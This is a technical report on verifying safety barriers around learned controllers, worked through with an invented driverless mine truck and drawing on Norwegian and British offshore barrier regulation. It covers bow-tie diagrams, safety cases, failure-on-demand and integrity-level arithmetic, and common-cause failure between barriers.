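# Verifying safety barriers around learned controllers in high-risk autonomous operations

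## What are safety barriers, and why are they placed around learned controllers?

A safety barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous situation, stops it from developing or limits the harm. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler and a trained operator who watches the pressure and can shut the boiler down. Oil companies, mines and airlines have relied on barriers for decades, because machines break and people make mistakes even when the work is carefully planned. Some of these industries now let a learned controller run part of the machinery. A controller turns sensor readings into commands. An ordinary controller follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a learned one gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. Engineers find learned controllers hard to verify directly, so they put barriers around them, and the argument that the operation is safe then depends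 largely on those barriers.

Norway's offshore regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA, since renamed Havtil), explains the purpose of barriers in *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017). A company should first design an operation to avoid dangerous situations, then add barriers to protect against those that still occur. PSA draws this lesson from accidents in which the basic design proved inadequate and the barriers failed, fell short or were missing, including the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which killed 11 people.

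A barrier usually has several parts, which PSA calls barrier elements. In a well at risk of a blowout, the pressure sensor is a technical element, the trained driller is an organisational element, and the driller's response to rising pressure is an operational element. PSA summarises how they fit together as "who does what with which equipment". Its auditors had found companies attending to the equipment and neglecting the people. Every element also needs performance requirements, which are verifiable statements of what it must do, how reliably, and under what conditions.

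### The bow-tie diagram

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A driverless truck hauls ore out of an open-pit mine, and a learned controller sets its speed and steering. The truck has two safety barriers. The first is an independent braking function, with its own distance sensor and its own connection to the brakes, which stops the truck when something is too close ahead. The second is a supervisor in a remote control room who watches several trucks and can stop any of them.

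Driverless haul trucks are already in use, and Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th at a gold mine in Nevada in 2026, Mining Connection reported. According to Mining Magazine, a central system essentially runs Komatsu's trucks by remote control, with on-board systems reacting if, say, a light vehicle strays into the path. The invented truck leaves much more to a learned controller, which nobody programmed line by line.

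Safety engineers often draw the barriers around such a machine as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle is the top event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard, as the Australian aviation regulator CASA explains in *Using our bowtie risk analysis*. Here the hazard is a very heavy machine moving on a road that people also use. The top event might be that the truck is approaching a parked pickup and the learned controller is not slowing it down, before anyone is hurt. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in *Creating BowTies* (2020), describes the top event as undesirable but recoverable, which is why the diagram has a right-hand side.

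Lines fan out from the knot, left to the threats that could cause the top event and right to its possible consequences. The threats include dust on the cameras and a wet ramp unlike any in the training data. The consequences include a crushed pickup and a swerve over the edge of the road. Barriers sit across these lines. A rule that halts haulage in heavy dust belongs on the left because it keeps a threat from causing the top event. The braking function and the supervisor's stop button belong on the right because they act after control is lost. A ban on people in the haulage area also belongs on the right, since it doesn't stop the truck but reduces the number of people it could hit. The Civil Aviation Authority's method then adds "escalation factors", which are conditions that could weaken a barrier, such as mud on the distance sensor or a supervisor busy with another truck.

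Mining inspectors already use a similar diagram. The NSW Resources Regulator's bow-tie diagram for mine roads has three unwanted events, and its *Principal hazard* (2025) concerns one of them, a collision involving autonomous and manned equipment.

A more general version comes from Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a study by the Norwegian assurance company DNV for Havtil. The central event in their bow-tie is that an AI-based system has delivered data or a command that makes the operation unsafe. Some of the threats could affect any computer, such as failing hardware or a hacker. Others come from learning: inadequate training, poor data, a model that fits its training data too closely, and conditions that have gradually changed since training.

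### How training produces a controller

The drilling contractor Patterson-UTI trained a controller to work out how many generators a drilling rig should keep running, and Whitfield (2026), in *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls*, describes how. The method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the program receives a *state* (power demand, what the rig is doing, which generators are on). It picks an *action* (add a generator, remove one, change nothing) and gets back a *reward*, a number that is higher when the choice saves fuel and still leaves enough power in reserve. Inside the program sits a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, the weights. Training nudges the weights until the network gives a good estimate, for every state *s* and action *a*, of the long-run value

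Q(s, a) = the expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the r's are the rewards still to come and γ, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The finished controller takes whichever action has the highest Q. Patterson-UTI's program practised on two months of recorded data from each of 104 land rigs, playing through the history "like a video game", in the words of the company's lead data scientist, Michael Zhang.

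Patterson-UTI's older system worked by rule, recommending a shutdown when power use reached a certain threshold. An engineer could find that threshold in the code and judge whether it was sensible. The learned version's code contains only generic instructions for multiplying and adding, and everything specific to drilling rigs is in the weights. No single weight means "keep a spare generator running during this operation", because the weights have their effect only in combination. In practice, the way to find out what the controller will do with a given set of readings is to feed them in and look. Markussen and colleagues point out that a software function usually has far too many possible combinations and sequences of inputs to test exhaustively, so passing every test is not sufficient evidence of safety.

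### Why the protection goes outside the controller

Markussen and colleagues make that last point about software in general. They think AI often makes an old problem worse without changing its nature, and they describe four ways industry already deals with software that nobody can fully check.

The operator can add an independent safety function that shuts the process down. If stopping is dangerous, the operator instead needs an independent control function that keeps the process safe. For example, a floating drilling rig cannot safely switch off the computer-controlled thrusters that hold it in position. A third option is to restrict the operation, usually by keeping people out of the danger zone. The fourth is to develop the control function itself well enough that people can rely on it continuously, as makers of aircraft, trains and cars do for critical systems. Markussen and colleagues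 call this by far the most demanding of the four. Norwegian offshore and maritime suppliers mostly combine the first three, on the assumption that control functions will occasionally fail.

Engineers put barriers around a learned controller mainly because the barriers are easier to verify than the controller. The truck's braking function compares a distance with a threshold. An engineer can examine it, test it and say fairly precisely what it will do, but can't do any of this for the network that steers. If a safety function triggers on its own sensors, and those sensors measure everything that separates safe operation from unsafe, the learned controller's behavior inside the limits may not matter much.

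The second "if" matters because sensors cover only some dangers. A distance sensor can detect an obstacle straight ahead, but not that a truck is drifting towards the edge of a ramp. Where no sensor covers the danger, a person has to notice it, and Markussen and colleagues warn that a controller facing a situation outside its training will not necessarily set off any alarm. They expect that detecting such situations will often be the main difficulty in using AI safely. Rodica Mihai, who studies drilling automation at the Norwegian research institute NORCE, argues more broadly in Havtil's *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations* that safety in autonomous drilling "cannot be reduced to individual functions or isolated technical barriers". She is concerned with how the parts work together, and above all with whether the crew can tell what the system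 is doing and when to step in.

### Three arrangements

What an operator has to show depends a good deal on where the learning sits.

In the simplest arrangement, a learned controller works inside conventional barriers. The invented truck works this way, and so did the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 test aircraft that the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA let machine-learning models fly. In 2022, engineers gave the jet new computers to run the models but left its 1990s system of "safety trips" unchanged. The system monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range, The Air Current reported.

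The barrier itself can also contain a learned part. Suppose the mine adds a camera and a network that recognises people to the braking function. The truck might now stop for someone the distance sensor would have missed, but the mine has a second learned component to verify, this one inside the barrier. Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in offshore safety functions in the near future, because the standards for these functions place a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to use it. They can imagine AI being added later as an extra, to trigger a shutdown that only a person can trigger today.

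Finally, a controller may keep learning while in use. Many learned controllers keep the same weights until someone installs a new version, but the EU AI Act's definition of AI systems also covers those that adapt after deployment, and researchers are building such controllers. For example, Andrianantara, Ghazi and colleagues (2026) developed two adaptive autopilots for the Cessna Citation X business jet, using a neural network controller as part of the design. If the mine truck adjusted its own steering every night based on the day's driving, the controller running on Friday would be different from the one an inspector approved on Monday.

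### Learned controllers in use

Some learned systems command equipment, while others only advise a person. For example, Patterson-UTI's generator program shows its recommendations on the driller's screen, and the driller accepts or dismisses them. A bad recommendation does no harm until the driller acts on it. The company presented the program in March 2026, after trials on nine rigs in 2023 and 2024 in which drillers ignored 5.9 fewer recommendations a day than they had with the rule-based system.

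At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents directly control the removal of acid gas from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built them, announced the deployment on 29 October 2025. Its engineers trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, checked their reliability, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gas), and operators intervened manually far less often.

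The software company Corva sends commands to drilling rigs from the cloud. Its program combines physics-based models with machine learning to set targets for the autodriller, the machine that controls how the bit advances. The program had drilled more than 3 million feet by June 2026, according to Fox (2026), who works for Corva, in *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation*. The driller enters operating limits, and the rig's control system rejects any target outside them. The control system therefore acts as a simple runtime safety filter, a component that checks each command before it reaches the machine. Fox adds that a lost connection should return control to the driller at once. A signal takes 5 to 7 seconds to travel from rig to cloud and back, so local controllers on the rig handle quick reactions.

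The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that, in a trial, a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite in orbit without human intervention. The satellite also carried two protective systems, a watchdog to detect situations the network had not been verified for and guardrails to intervene near safety limits. Both ran in "shadow mode", so the satellite did not depend on them, but engineers could see how each would have responded.

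### The safety case

The usual way to persuade a regulator that a barrier is good enough is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case has three layers. For the mine truck, the claim at the top might be that the truck is acceptably safe on the mapped haul roads in daylight. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones: the mine has identified the ways in which the truck could hurt someone, each of them has a barrier, and each barrier does what the mine needs it to do. The bottom layer is the evidence, such as records of braking tests on a loaded truck, or timings from drills in which a supervisor had to stop one.

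Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, give a template for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, which they split into safety inside and outside the conditions its designers intended it for. The mine would therefore need an argument about fog even if it never meant to run trucks in fog. They also ask for separate support where an argument could lack substance, such as the list of hazardous scenarios, because a truck with excellent brakes can still be unsafe if a danger is missing from that list.

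Regulators have begun to press for this kind of demonstration. Havtil audited the oil company Vår Energi in December 2025 and found serious breaches in how the company had qualified automated drilling technology, whether learned or not. Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) records that on 5 February 2026 the regulator ordered the company to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using such systems before putting them into operation, and to make sure the criteria reflect current conditions of use. Both controllers and their conditions of use change over time, but Hawkins and colleagues confine their guidance to work before deployment.

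## What must a safety case show for each barrier?

The mine's safety case depends on the claim that each barrier does what the mine needs. Nobody can test that claim until someone writes down what each barrier must do. Offshore regulators in Norway and Britain have required oil companies to do this for years, and most of their method transfers to a truck with little trouble.

### From a hazard to a requirement

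The Norwegian method starts with a dangerous situation. The company defines the barrier function, which is what has to happen in that situation. It then chooses the barrier elements to carry it out, writes performance requirements for them, and verifies that they meet those requirements.

PSA gives the example of a gas leak. The function is to reduce the risk of an explosion. Part of that is making the leak smaller and shorter, and one way to do so is to lower the pressure in the leaking section of pipe. Physical parts, namely push buttons, the logic of the fire and gas system, and valves, appear only at this level.

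For the mine truck, the dangerous situation is that the learned controller is not slowing down for a parked pickup, which is the top event of the bow-tie diagram. The barrier function is to stop the truck before it reaches the pickup. The elements are the distance sensor, a small computer that reads it, and the valve that applies the brakes. The mine can write requirements for all of them without knowing why the learned controller failed to slow down.

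PSA is strict about what counts as a barrier element because many people in the industry call anything that might help prevent an accident a barrier. That usage is too vague to support verifiable requirements. In PSA's view, when someone follows a written procedure, the barrier element is the person or the action. The procedure may be useful, but it is not an element. By the same reasoning, a mine could not list good training data as a barrier. Good data may make the dangerous situation rarer, but they perform no function once the truck is heading for the pickup.

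PSA also usually prefers a passive barrier, such as a bank of rock along the edge of a ramp, to one that has to be activated, and automatic activation to activation by a person. Equipment is quick and always present, but it works poorly in situations that its designers did not foresee. People handle those situations better, though they are slower and may misread what is happening. This is a fair argument for giving the truck both an automatic brake and a supervisor.

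Much of this is binding law in Norway. Under PSA's *The management regulations* (2010), companies must use risk analyses to set specific performance requirements. Staff must know which barriers exist, what each is for, what requirements it must meet, and which barriers are out of order. The company must repair a weakened barrier or compensate for it. A mine following these rules would have to tell its supervisors if a truck's distance sensor was faulty, and perhaps park the truck until a technician fixed the sensor.

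### Functionality, integrity and robustness

PSA wants every barrier element to have three properties. Functionality is the effect the element has on the course of events when it is in place and working. For the truck's braking function, that means stopping the truck in time. Integrity is the element's ability to be in place and intact whenever it is needed. Brakes with a valve that has rusted shut lack integrity, however powerful they are. Robustness is the ability to work in conditions somewhat different from the intended ones and to survive the accident itself. A braking function that works on a dry road but not on a wet ramp lacks robustness, and so does one whose cable runs through the front bumper, where the first impact would cut it.

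Companies normally base the requirement on the most serious incident. The braking function therefore has to stop a fully loaded truck on the steepest descent, even if it will mostly be needed on level ground. PSA also wants companies to identify conditions in which they cannot expect an element to work at all, such as weather too rough to launch a rescue boat. For the distance sensor, the equivalent is the dust density at which it can no longer detect a pickup.

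The same three properties apply to people. For functionality, PSA's examples are competence and participation in drills; for integrity, availability and mobilisation time; and for robustness, trained deputies in key roles. In an example about intruders, the cameras must pick out a person walking, creeping or jumping in any weather, and the guard must check an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. Some requirements for people involve judgement instead of a number. PSA notes that attending a course is not always enough, so the company also has to assess what the person learned.

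Stating how long a person's task takes can show that a barrier is missing. Suppose the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice an alarm, find the right truck on the screen and press stop. At 40 km/h, the truck travels 111 metres in that time, before the brakes begin to act. If the pickup is 60 metres ahead, the supervisor can't prevent the collision, although the bow-tie diagram shows two barriers on that line. The supervisor could still help with a slower danger, such as a truck that has taken the wrong haul road and is heading for a work crew a kilometre away. The safety case must therefore state which dangers each barrier is for.

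PSA recommends verifying equipment through testing, inspection and maintenance. For people, it suggests safety drills and table-top simulations, in which a team talks through an accident and its response. Real alarms provide evidence about both, as long as the company records what happened and compares it with the requirement. PSA acknowledges that a company may not be able to rehearse every major accident, and that people have to repeat drills because competence fades.

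### The British verification scheme

British law also treats each element separately and specifies in some detail who has to check it. It applies to "safety and environmental-critical elements", or safety-critical elements for short. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) define these as parts of an installation and its equipment, "including computer programmes", whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent such an accident or limit its effects.

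The British definition matters for learned controllers because it covers more than barriers. If a learned controller ran part of a drilling rig and its failure could contribute substantially to a blowout, the controller itself would probably be a safety-critical element. The company would then have to show that the controller was suitable, and putting barriers around it would not obviously remove that duty. But the British definition covers only equipment and software, while the Norwegian one also includes people. The British verification scheme therefore covers a driller's instruments but not the driller, who can be a barrier element in Norway.

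The company that runs the installation must set up this scheme before a production platform's design is complete, or before a mobile drilling rig enters British waters to work. The company lists the installation's safety-critical elements and draws up a written scheme with a verifier, an "independent and competent person". It must record any reservations the verifier has about the list or the scheme. The verifier then examines the elements, tests them where appropriate, reads designs and certificates, looks at work in progress and reports any faults. The company must act on the reports and record what it did. The scheme stays in effect for as long as the installation exists, and the company sends any material change to the safety case to the verifier for comment.

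Under Schedule 4 of the regulations, the scheme must cover "the nature and frequency of examination and testing", but the schedule sets no fixed intervals. This is sensible, because a fire pump and a steel leg deteriorate in different ways. A company that tests yearly therefore needs a reason why a year is short enough, and can't justify the interval by pointing to the law.

An independent verifier must not examine anything it is or has been responsible for, and it must be sufficiently separate from the management system responsible for what it examines. However, the company chooses its own verifier. Potter and Holroyd (2017) explain how this arrangement arose in *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification*. Britain introduced certification after the drilling rig Sea Gem was lost in the North Sea, and the government appointed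 six certifying authorities, which the companies paid. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, the regulator moved to the present system and made each company responsible for its verifier's competence. A verifier may be reluctant to criticise a client that can replace it, which is presumably why the written note of reservations is useful.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the regime, and its *Verification that safety critical elements are 'suitable'* explains what verifiers should look for. An element is suitable if it meets its performance standard, which depends on both its design and its upkeep. Some companies had assumed that verifiers only needed to check upkeep, which HSE calls incorrect. A mine could maintain the truck's brakes perfectly and still find that they were too weak for the load. HSE expects the verifier to see enough of the evidence, though not all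 of it, to be confident that the company's process would deliver a relatively error-free element. A favourable report is therefore partly evidence about the process, and the verifier can still miss an individual fault.

Maintenance records are often weaker evidence than companies think. HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition* reports that maintenance systems often lacked necessary information that companies claimed they held, because the routines did not include the right questions or staff had not recorded the answers properly. If a technician writes only "sensor serviced", nobody can tell from the record whether the sensor was working beforehand. HSE wants the record to show what the technician tested, its condition, what repairs it needed and what extra safeguards applied while it was out of action.

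A company also needs the authorities to accept its safety case before it can operate. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". Inspectors judge whether the document makes a reasoned case for health and safety. They read the legal word "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove", and they accept the case on the information in it, without verifying that information. This guidance covers an older set of regulations, which now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries, according to HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*. Under the 2015 regulations, the authorities still accept a document and the verifier still examines the equipment. Acceptance is therefore poor evidence that a particular brake works, and the mine would do better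 to look at the test records.

### How integrity becomes a number

Engineers express the integrity of an automatic barrier as its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when it is needed. A barrier such as the truck's braking function is idle nearly all the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until a test reveals it or the barrier is needed.

Suppose such failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, and a technician tests the device every τ hours and repairs it if necessary. Straight after a test, the device works. The chance that it has failed t hours later is

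1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

where the approximation is good as long as λt is small. The probability rises in a nearly straight line from 0 to λτ, and the next test brings it back to 0. A demand can come at any point in the interval, so the useful figure is the average height of that line:

PFD (average) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

If a device has 0.000001 dangerous undetected failures per hour, or about one in 114 years, and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00438. It would fail on roughly one demand in 230. The probability rises between tests, reaching about 0.0088 just before the next one. Testing twice a year halves both the average and this peak.

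Havtil refers companies to several standards for safety systems, including IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic ones. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, level 1 means an average PFD between 0.1 and 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 ends at 0.00001. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association recommends levels for Norway's oil industry in its own guideline, *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020).

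The example device's PFD of 0.0044 is within the range for level 2, but Abrahamsen (2010) explains that a level belongs to the whole safety function, so it's wrong to speak of a "SIL 2 sensor". The truck needs its sensor, computer and brake valve to work together. Suppose the sensor has the failure rate above, the computer's hardware a tenth of it, and the valve one and a half times as much. The rates add up to 0.0000026 per hour, so with yearly tests the function has a PFD of about 0.011, which is in level 1. Testing every six months would lower the PFD to 0.0057, which is in level 2. This gives the mine a reason for its test interval. However, Abrahamsen adds that a level also brings design requirements, which become stricter as the level rises. More frequent testing does not satisfy those requirements.

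The formula also assumes that each test finds every dangerous fault, but a technician might check that the valve receives its electrical signal without checking that the brakes clamp. If the yearly test on the original device misses a tenth of its faults, and these remain hidden for ten years until an overhaul, the average PFD over the decade rises from the calculated 0.0044 to about 0.0083, even if the mine carries out every test on schedule.

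#### Where the learned controller comes back in

The PFD of the braking function does not depend on the learned controller, as long as the two are properly separate. The number of collisions does, because the controller's mistakes create the demands. If the controller misses an obstacle once every ten years on each truck, and the braking function has a PFD of 0.0044, the expected number of collisions is

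0.1 demands a year × 0.0044 = 0.00044 collisions per truck per year.

Suppose a new version of the controller misses an obstacle every month. The same multiplication no longer works, because it gives 0.053 collisions a year when the braking function fails only about 0.0088 times a year. With monthly demands, a hidden fault will usually cause a collision long before the yearly test can find it. The collision rate is therefore close to the failure rate, almost twenty times what it was with the old controller, and yearly tests hardly reduce it.

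For this reason, IEC 61508 uses the average PFD only for functions that face no more than about one demand a year. Above that rate, it uses dangerous failures per hour, and on that scale the example device reaches only level 1. A mine can't know which measure applies until it has counted how often the learned controller needs the brake to intervene. The barrier's safety case therefore needs at least this evidence about the controller.

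The formula also fits software badly. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter on software in safety functions, describes average PFD as mainly a hardware concept. It treats an on-demand program as a Bernoulli process, in which every demand has the same chance of failure, however many came before it. Software doesn't wear out, so any mistake in the braking function's program was there on the first day, and repeating a test that the program passed last year will not find it. The formula λτ/2 can cover the truck's sensor and valve, but the program needs a different kind of evidence.

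### What separate evidence can miss

A mine could verify that each barrier meets its written requirement and still have an accident because of how the barriers affect one another. For example, wind might blow dust onto the distance sensors of nine trucks. Each truck's braking function detects the blocked sensor and stops the truck, as required. The supervisor has passed every drill, but the drills had only one or two trucks stopped at a time. With nine alarms on the screen, the supervisor overlooks a tenth truck that has taken the wrong road.

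Potter and Holroyd, who work for the offshore regulator HSE, warn about unforeseen links between barriers and about common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several of them. They also found that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date "line of sight" from the specific hazards of an installation to the elements that protect against them. Their example of what can follow is the Interocean 2, a mobile rig that sank while moving between fields. Its stability assessment assumed the kind of damage a ship might cause in a collision, so checking the rig against that assessment would not have covered the accident that happened. The towline was lost, and cargo shifted and tore off vents on the deck, so water could enter a large central space.

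PSA sees a similar risk when specialists divide up a barrier. One department may look after a safety valve, another its instruments and a third the pipe, with nobody looking at the whole barrier. PSA adds that several small faults can be critical in combination. Norwegian law requires companies to consider each fault both by itself and together with other faults.

HSE tried a more active approach in the pilot project that Potter and Holroyd describe. Specialists from several disciplines read an installation's safety case, performance standards and verification reports. They usually met twice, looked for links between their findings, and picked two or three issues for inspectors to pursue with the company and its verifier. Potter and Holroyd say the approach has consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they give no figures.

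This is a reasonable reply to the criticism. A company can write a joint requirement for two barriers and test them together, but somebody has to think of the combination first. That is probably harder with a learned controller, which may react oddly when several trucks ahead of it stop without warning.

### The mine truck's evidence

The table below shows the chain for the truck, and its last row covers the two barriers together. The figures are invented, and a real mine would take them from its own risk analysis. The six-month interval for the braking function comes from the calculation above.

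| Barrier element | Performance requirement | Robustness condition | Evidence | Verifier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking function: stopping the truck | Stops a fully loaded truck at 40 km/h at least 10 m short of a parked pickup | Wet road on the steepest ramp; still works if the learned controller's computer loses power | Braking trials with a dummy pickup; review of the design | Outside engineer with no part in the design or maintenance | Before first use, then yearly and after changes to brakes, tyres or load |
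| Braking function: being ready | Average PFD below 0.01 for sensor, computer hardware and valve together, with no more than one demand a year | Stops the truck if dust or mud blocks the sensor | Full test from sensor to brakes; record of each fault as found; count of real demands; separate evidence for the program | Mine technician tests; outside engineer checks the records and repeats a sample | Test every six months; demand count monthly |
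| Supervisor | Stops the correct truck within 10 seconds of a wrong-road alarm | End of a night shift, with other alarms sounding; a trained deputy is available | Unannounced drills, simulator exercises and timings from real alarms | Assessor from outside the control room's management | Before working alone, then every three months |
| Stop button and radio link | Brakes begin to act within 1 second of the button press | Works everywhere on the haul roads; truck stops by itself if the link fails | Button test on a moving truck; signal survey of the pit | Mine technician tests; outside radio engineer checks the survey | Button test every shift; survey monthly, because the pit changes shape |
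| Both barriers together | Supervisor still notices and stops a truck on the wrong road while braking functions are halting others | Heavy dust, with nine trucks stopped at once | Joint exercise; review by brake, radio and control-room specialists | Mixed team with a leader from outside the mine | Yearly, and after a change to either barrier or to the learned controller |

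## When does a barrier count as independent of the learned controller?

The mine truck's collision rate, 0.00044 a year, came from multiplying how often the learned controller misses an obstacle by how often the braking function fails. This is correct only if the braking function is equally likely to work whether or not the controller has missed an obstacle. If one fault can disable both, the braking function will tend to fail when the controller does, however good its test record.

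Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence" between barriers. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) explain in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that a company needs measures, in design or operation, to prevent several barrier elements from failing at once. Complete independence is unrealistic because two devices on the same truck always share something, even if it is only the weather. An engineer therefore has to find out what they share and decide whether it matters.

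### From the sensor to the brake

The mine could list the parts of both systems and check that no part appears in both. *Quantifying Independence Redundancy in Systems*, a 2023 paper, favours comparing components because whole processing paths are harder to compare, but it acknowledges that independent components do not guarantee independent paths. Following the signal along its whole path is safer. Suppose an engineer does this on the truck and finds the following.

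| Link | Braking function | Learned controller | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Distance sensor on the front | Cameras and a laser scanner on the cab | Dust, rain and mud; the technician who cleans and aligns them |
| Power | Own cable and fuse | Own cable and fuse | The truck's battery |
| Computer | Small separate computer | Large computer for the neural network | A cabinet and its cooling fan |
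| Logic | Compares distance with a threshold that rises with speed | Trained network | The wheel-speed sensor |
| Communications | Own wire to its valve | The truck's data network | The laptop that updates both |
| Brake | Own valve | Own valve | Hydraulic pressure and brake discs |

A battery shared by the learned controller and the barrier may be harmless if the brakes clamp whenever the power fails, because a dead battery then stops the truck. Sharing a component is dangerous only when its failure can leave the truck moving.

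The wheel-speed sensor is a more serious problem because a single fault in it can both create the demand on the barrier and defeat the barrier. If the sensor reads 20 km/h when the truck is doing 40, the controller drives too fast, and the braking function allows for only about a quarter of the braking distance the truck needs.

Shared hydraulics can also cause separate valves to fail together. Hauge and colleagues describe a facility where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves were all powered by one hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines. Hauge and colleagues say the reliability calculation should ideally include such a unit as a separate component.

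The learned controller can also weaken the barrier. If it holds the brakes on down a long ramp, the discs overheat, and the braking function then has to stop the truck with weakened brakes. This is a cascading failure, in which a problem in one component changes the conditions under which another operates. The usual common-cause calculations don't cover such failures, so the mine would need a separate safeguard, such as a limit on brake temperature.

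### Detecting the danger without the AI system

Markussen and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the right-hand side of their bow-tie diagram for AI systems, where they place independent functions, restrictions on the operation, and manual override. They add that an override is not independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI, whatever caused the problem.

Suppose the supervisor's stop command went to the learned controller's computer, where a small program passed it on to the brakes. The override would still work if the network misinterpreted the road but the computer kept running. If the computer froze, however, the truck would lose both the learned controller and the override. The mine can't choose which failure will occur, so it can't rely on this override.

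A separate computer is not enough, because something or someone still has to detect the danger. Markussen and colleagues point out that override, independent control and shutdown all depend on detection. To work whatever the cause, these barriers need detection that does not rely on the system containing the AI and that comes early enough for the barrier to take effect. Markussen and colleagues expect this to be the main difficulty in many cases.

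A supervisor with a stop button still depends on the learned controller if the supervisor's screen maps only the obstacles that the controller has detected. If the controller misses a pickup, the map shows an empty road, and the supervisor has no reason to press the button, even though the button and its radio link both work. A live picture from a separate camera would remove this dependence, though a busy supervisor might still not notice the pickup.

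Markussen and colleagues also suggest comparing the AI's results with those of a different technology, and want the industry to explore automatic detection. *AI on the fast track*, a summary of their study by the regulator Havtil, repeats the expectation that a lack of independent detection will limit where companies can safely use AI.

### Policy-independent barriers

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, offer a definition that an engineer can apply to one hazard at a time. A barrier is policy-independent if it does not rely on the learned policy, which here means the learned controller, in order to act. Their examples include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit, a separately enforced speed restriction and an independently evaluated safety filter. They then calculate a coverage figure:

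coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier / all critical hazards

Suppose the mine lists five critical hazards: hitting a vehicle, hitting a person, going over the edge of a ramp, taking the wrong road, and tipping over in a bend. The braking function covers vehicles and people ahead, a bank of rock covers the edge, and the supervisor's stop button covers the wrong road. Nothing covers tipping over, so the coverage is 4/5, or 0.8. The gap is the useful result because the safety argument for tipping over still rests on the learned controller, and a new version could invalidate the evidence.

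Yang and colleagues warn that coverage does not measure the remaining risk and is not a certification threshold. A barrier is only as dependable as the sensing, timing and integrity of the channel that operates it. If the mine fitted a distance sensor that missed half of all pickups, coverage would still be 0.8.

Their definition also concerns how a barrier acts, while Markussen and colleagues give equal weight to how anyone knows that it should act. The supervisor's stop button meets the definition even if the screen shows only what the learned controller has detected. A mine that relied on the coverage figure alone would miss this dependence on the controller, so its safety case should cover both how a barrier acts and how anyone knows that it should.

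### The arithmetic of shared failures

Even a little sharing can cancel most of the benefit of a second device. Suppose the mine fits a second distance sensor, and either sensor can trigger the brakes. Each has 0.000001 dangerous undetected failures per hour, and a technician tests both once a year. The periodic-test formula gives each sensor an average PFD of 0.0044.

If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both have failed *t* hours after the test is about (λt)². The average over the test interval τ is

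(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3 = 0.00876²/3 ≈ 0.000026

Squaring 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because both sensors are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn against combining averages in this way.

Now suppose some failures disable both sensors at once. The usual way to include them is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508. The model splits each sensor's failure rate λ into a separate part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ. For the two sensors,

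PFD (average) ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The squared term is the chance that both sensors have failed separately. The other term treats the shared failures as those of a single device, because one event is enough to disable both sensors. If 10 per cent of failures are shared, β is 0.1 and the result is

0.000021 + 0.000438 ≈ 0.00046

The pair is unavailable about 18 times as often as it would be with full independence, and shared failures account for 95 per cent of the total. The shared term dominates because one unlikely event is enough to disable both members of the pair, while the squared term represents two such events happening together. With these figures, the shared term exceeds the squared term once β is above about 0.6 per cent.

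| Share of failures in common (β) | Average PFD of the pair | Part due to shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | None |
| 1% | 0.000069 | 64% |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.00046 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.00089 | 98% |

A third identical sensor would hardly help, because in this model the shared event would disable it too. Separating the two sensors well enough to halve β would help almost as much as making each twice as reliable.

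The value of β is hard to determine. *Per-State Signatures* gives typical values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed equipment, and larger ones where devices share their environment, design or maintenance. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and suggest values of 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's data handbook. Of 44 hidden dangerous failures in fire dampers, 23 were part of common-cause events.

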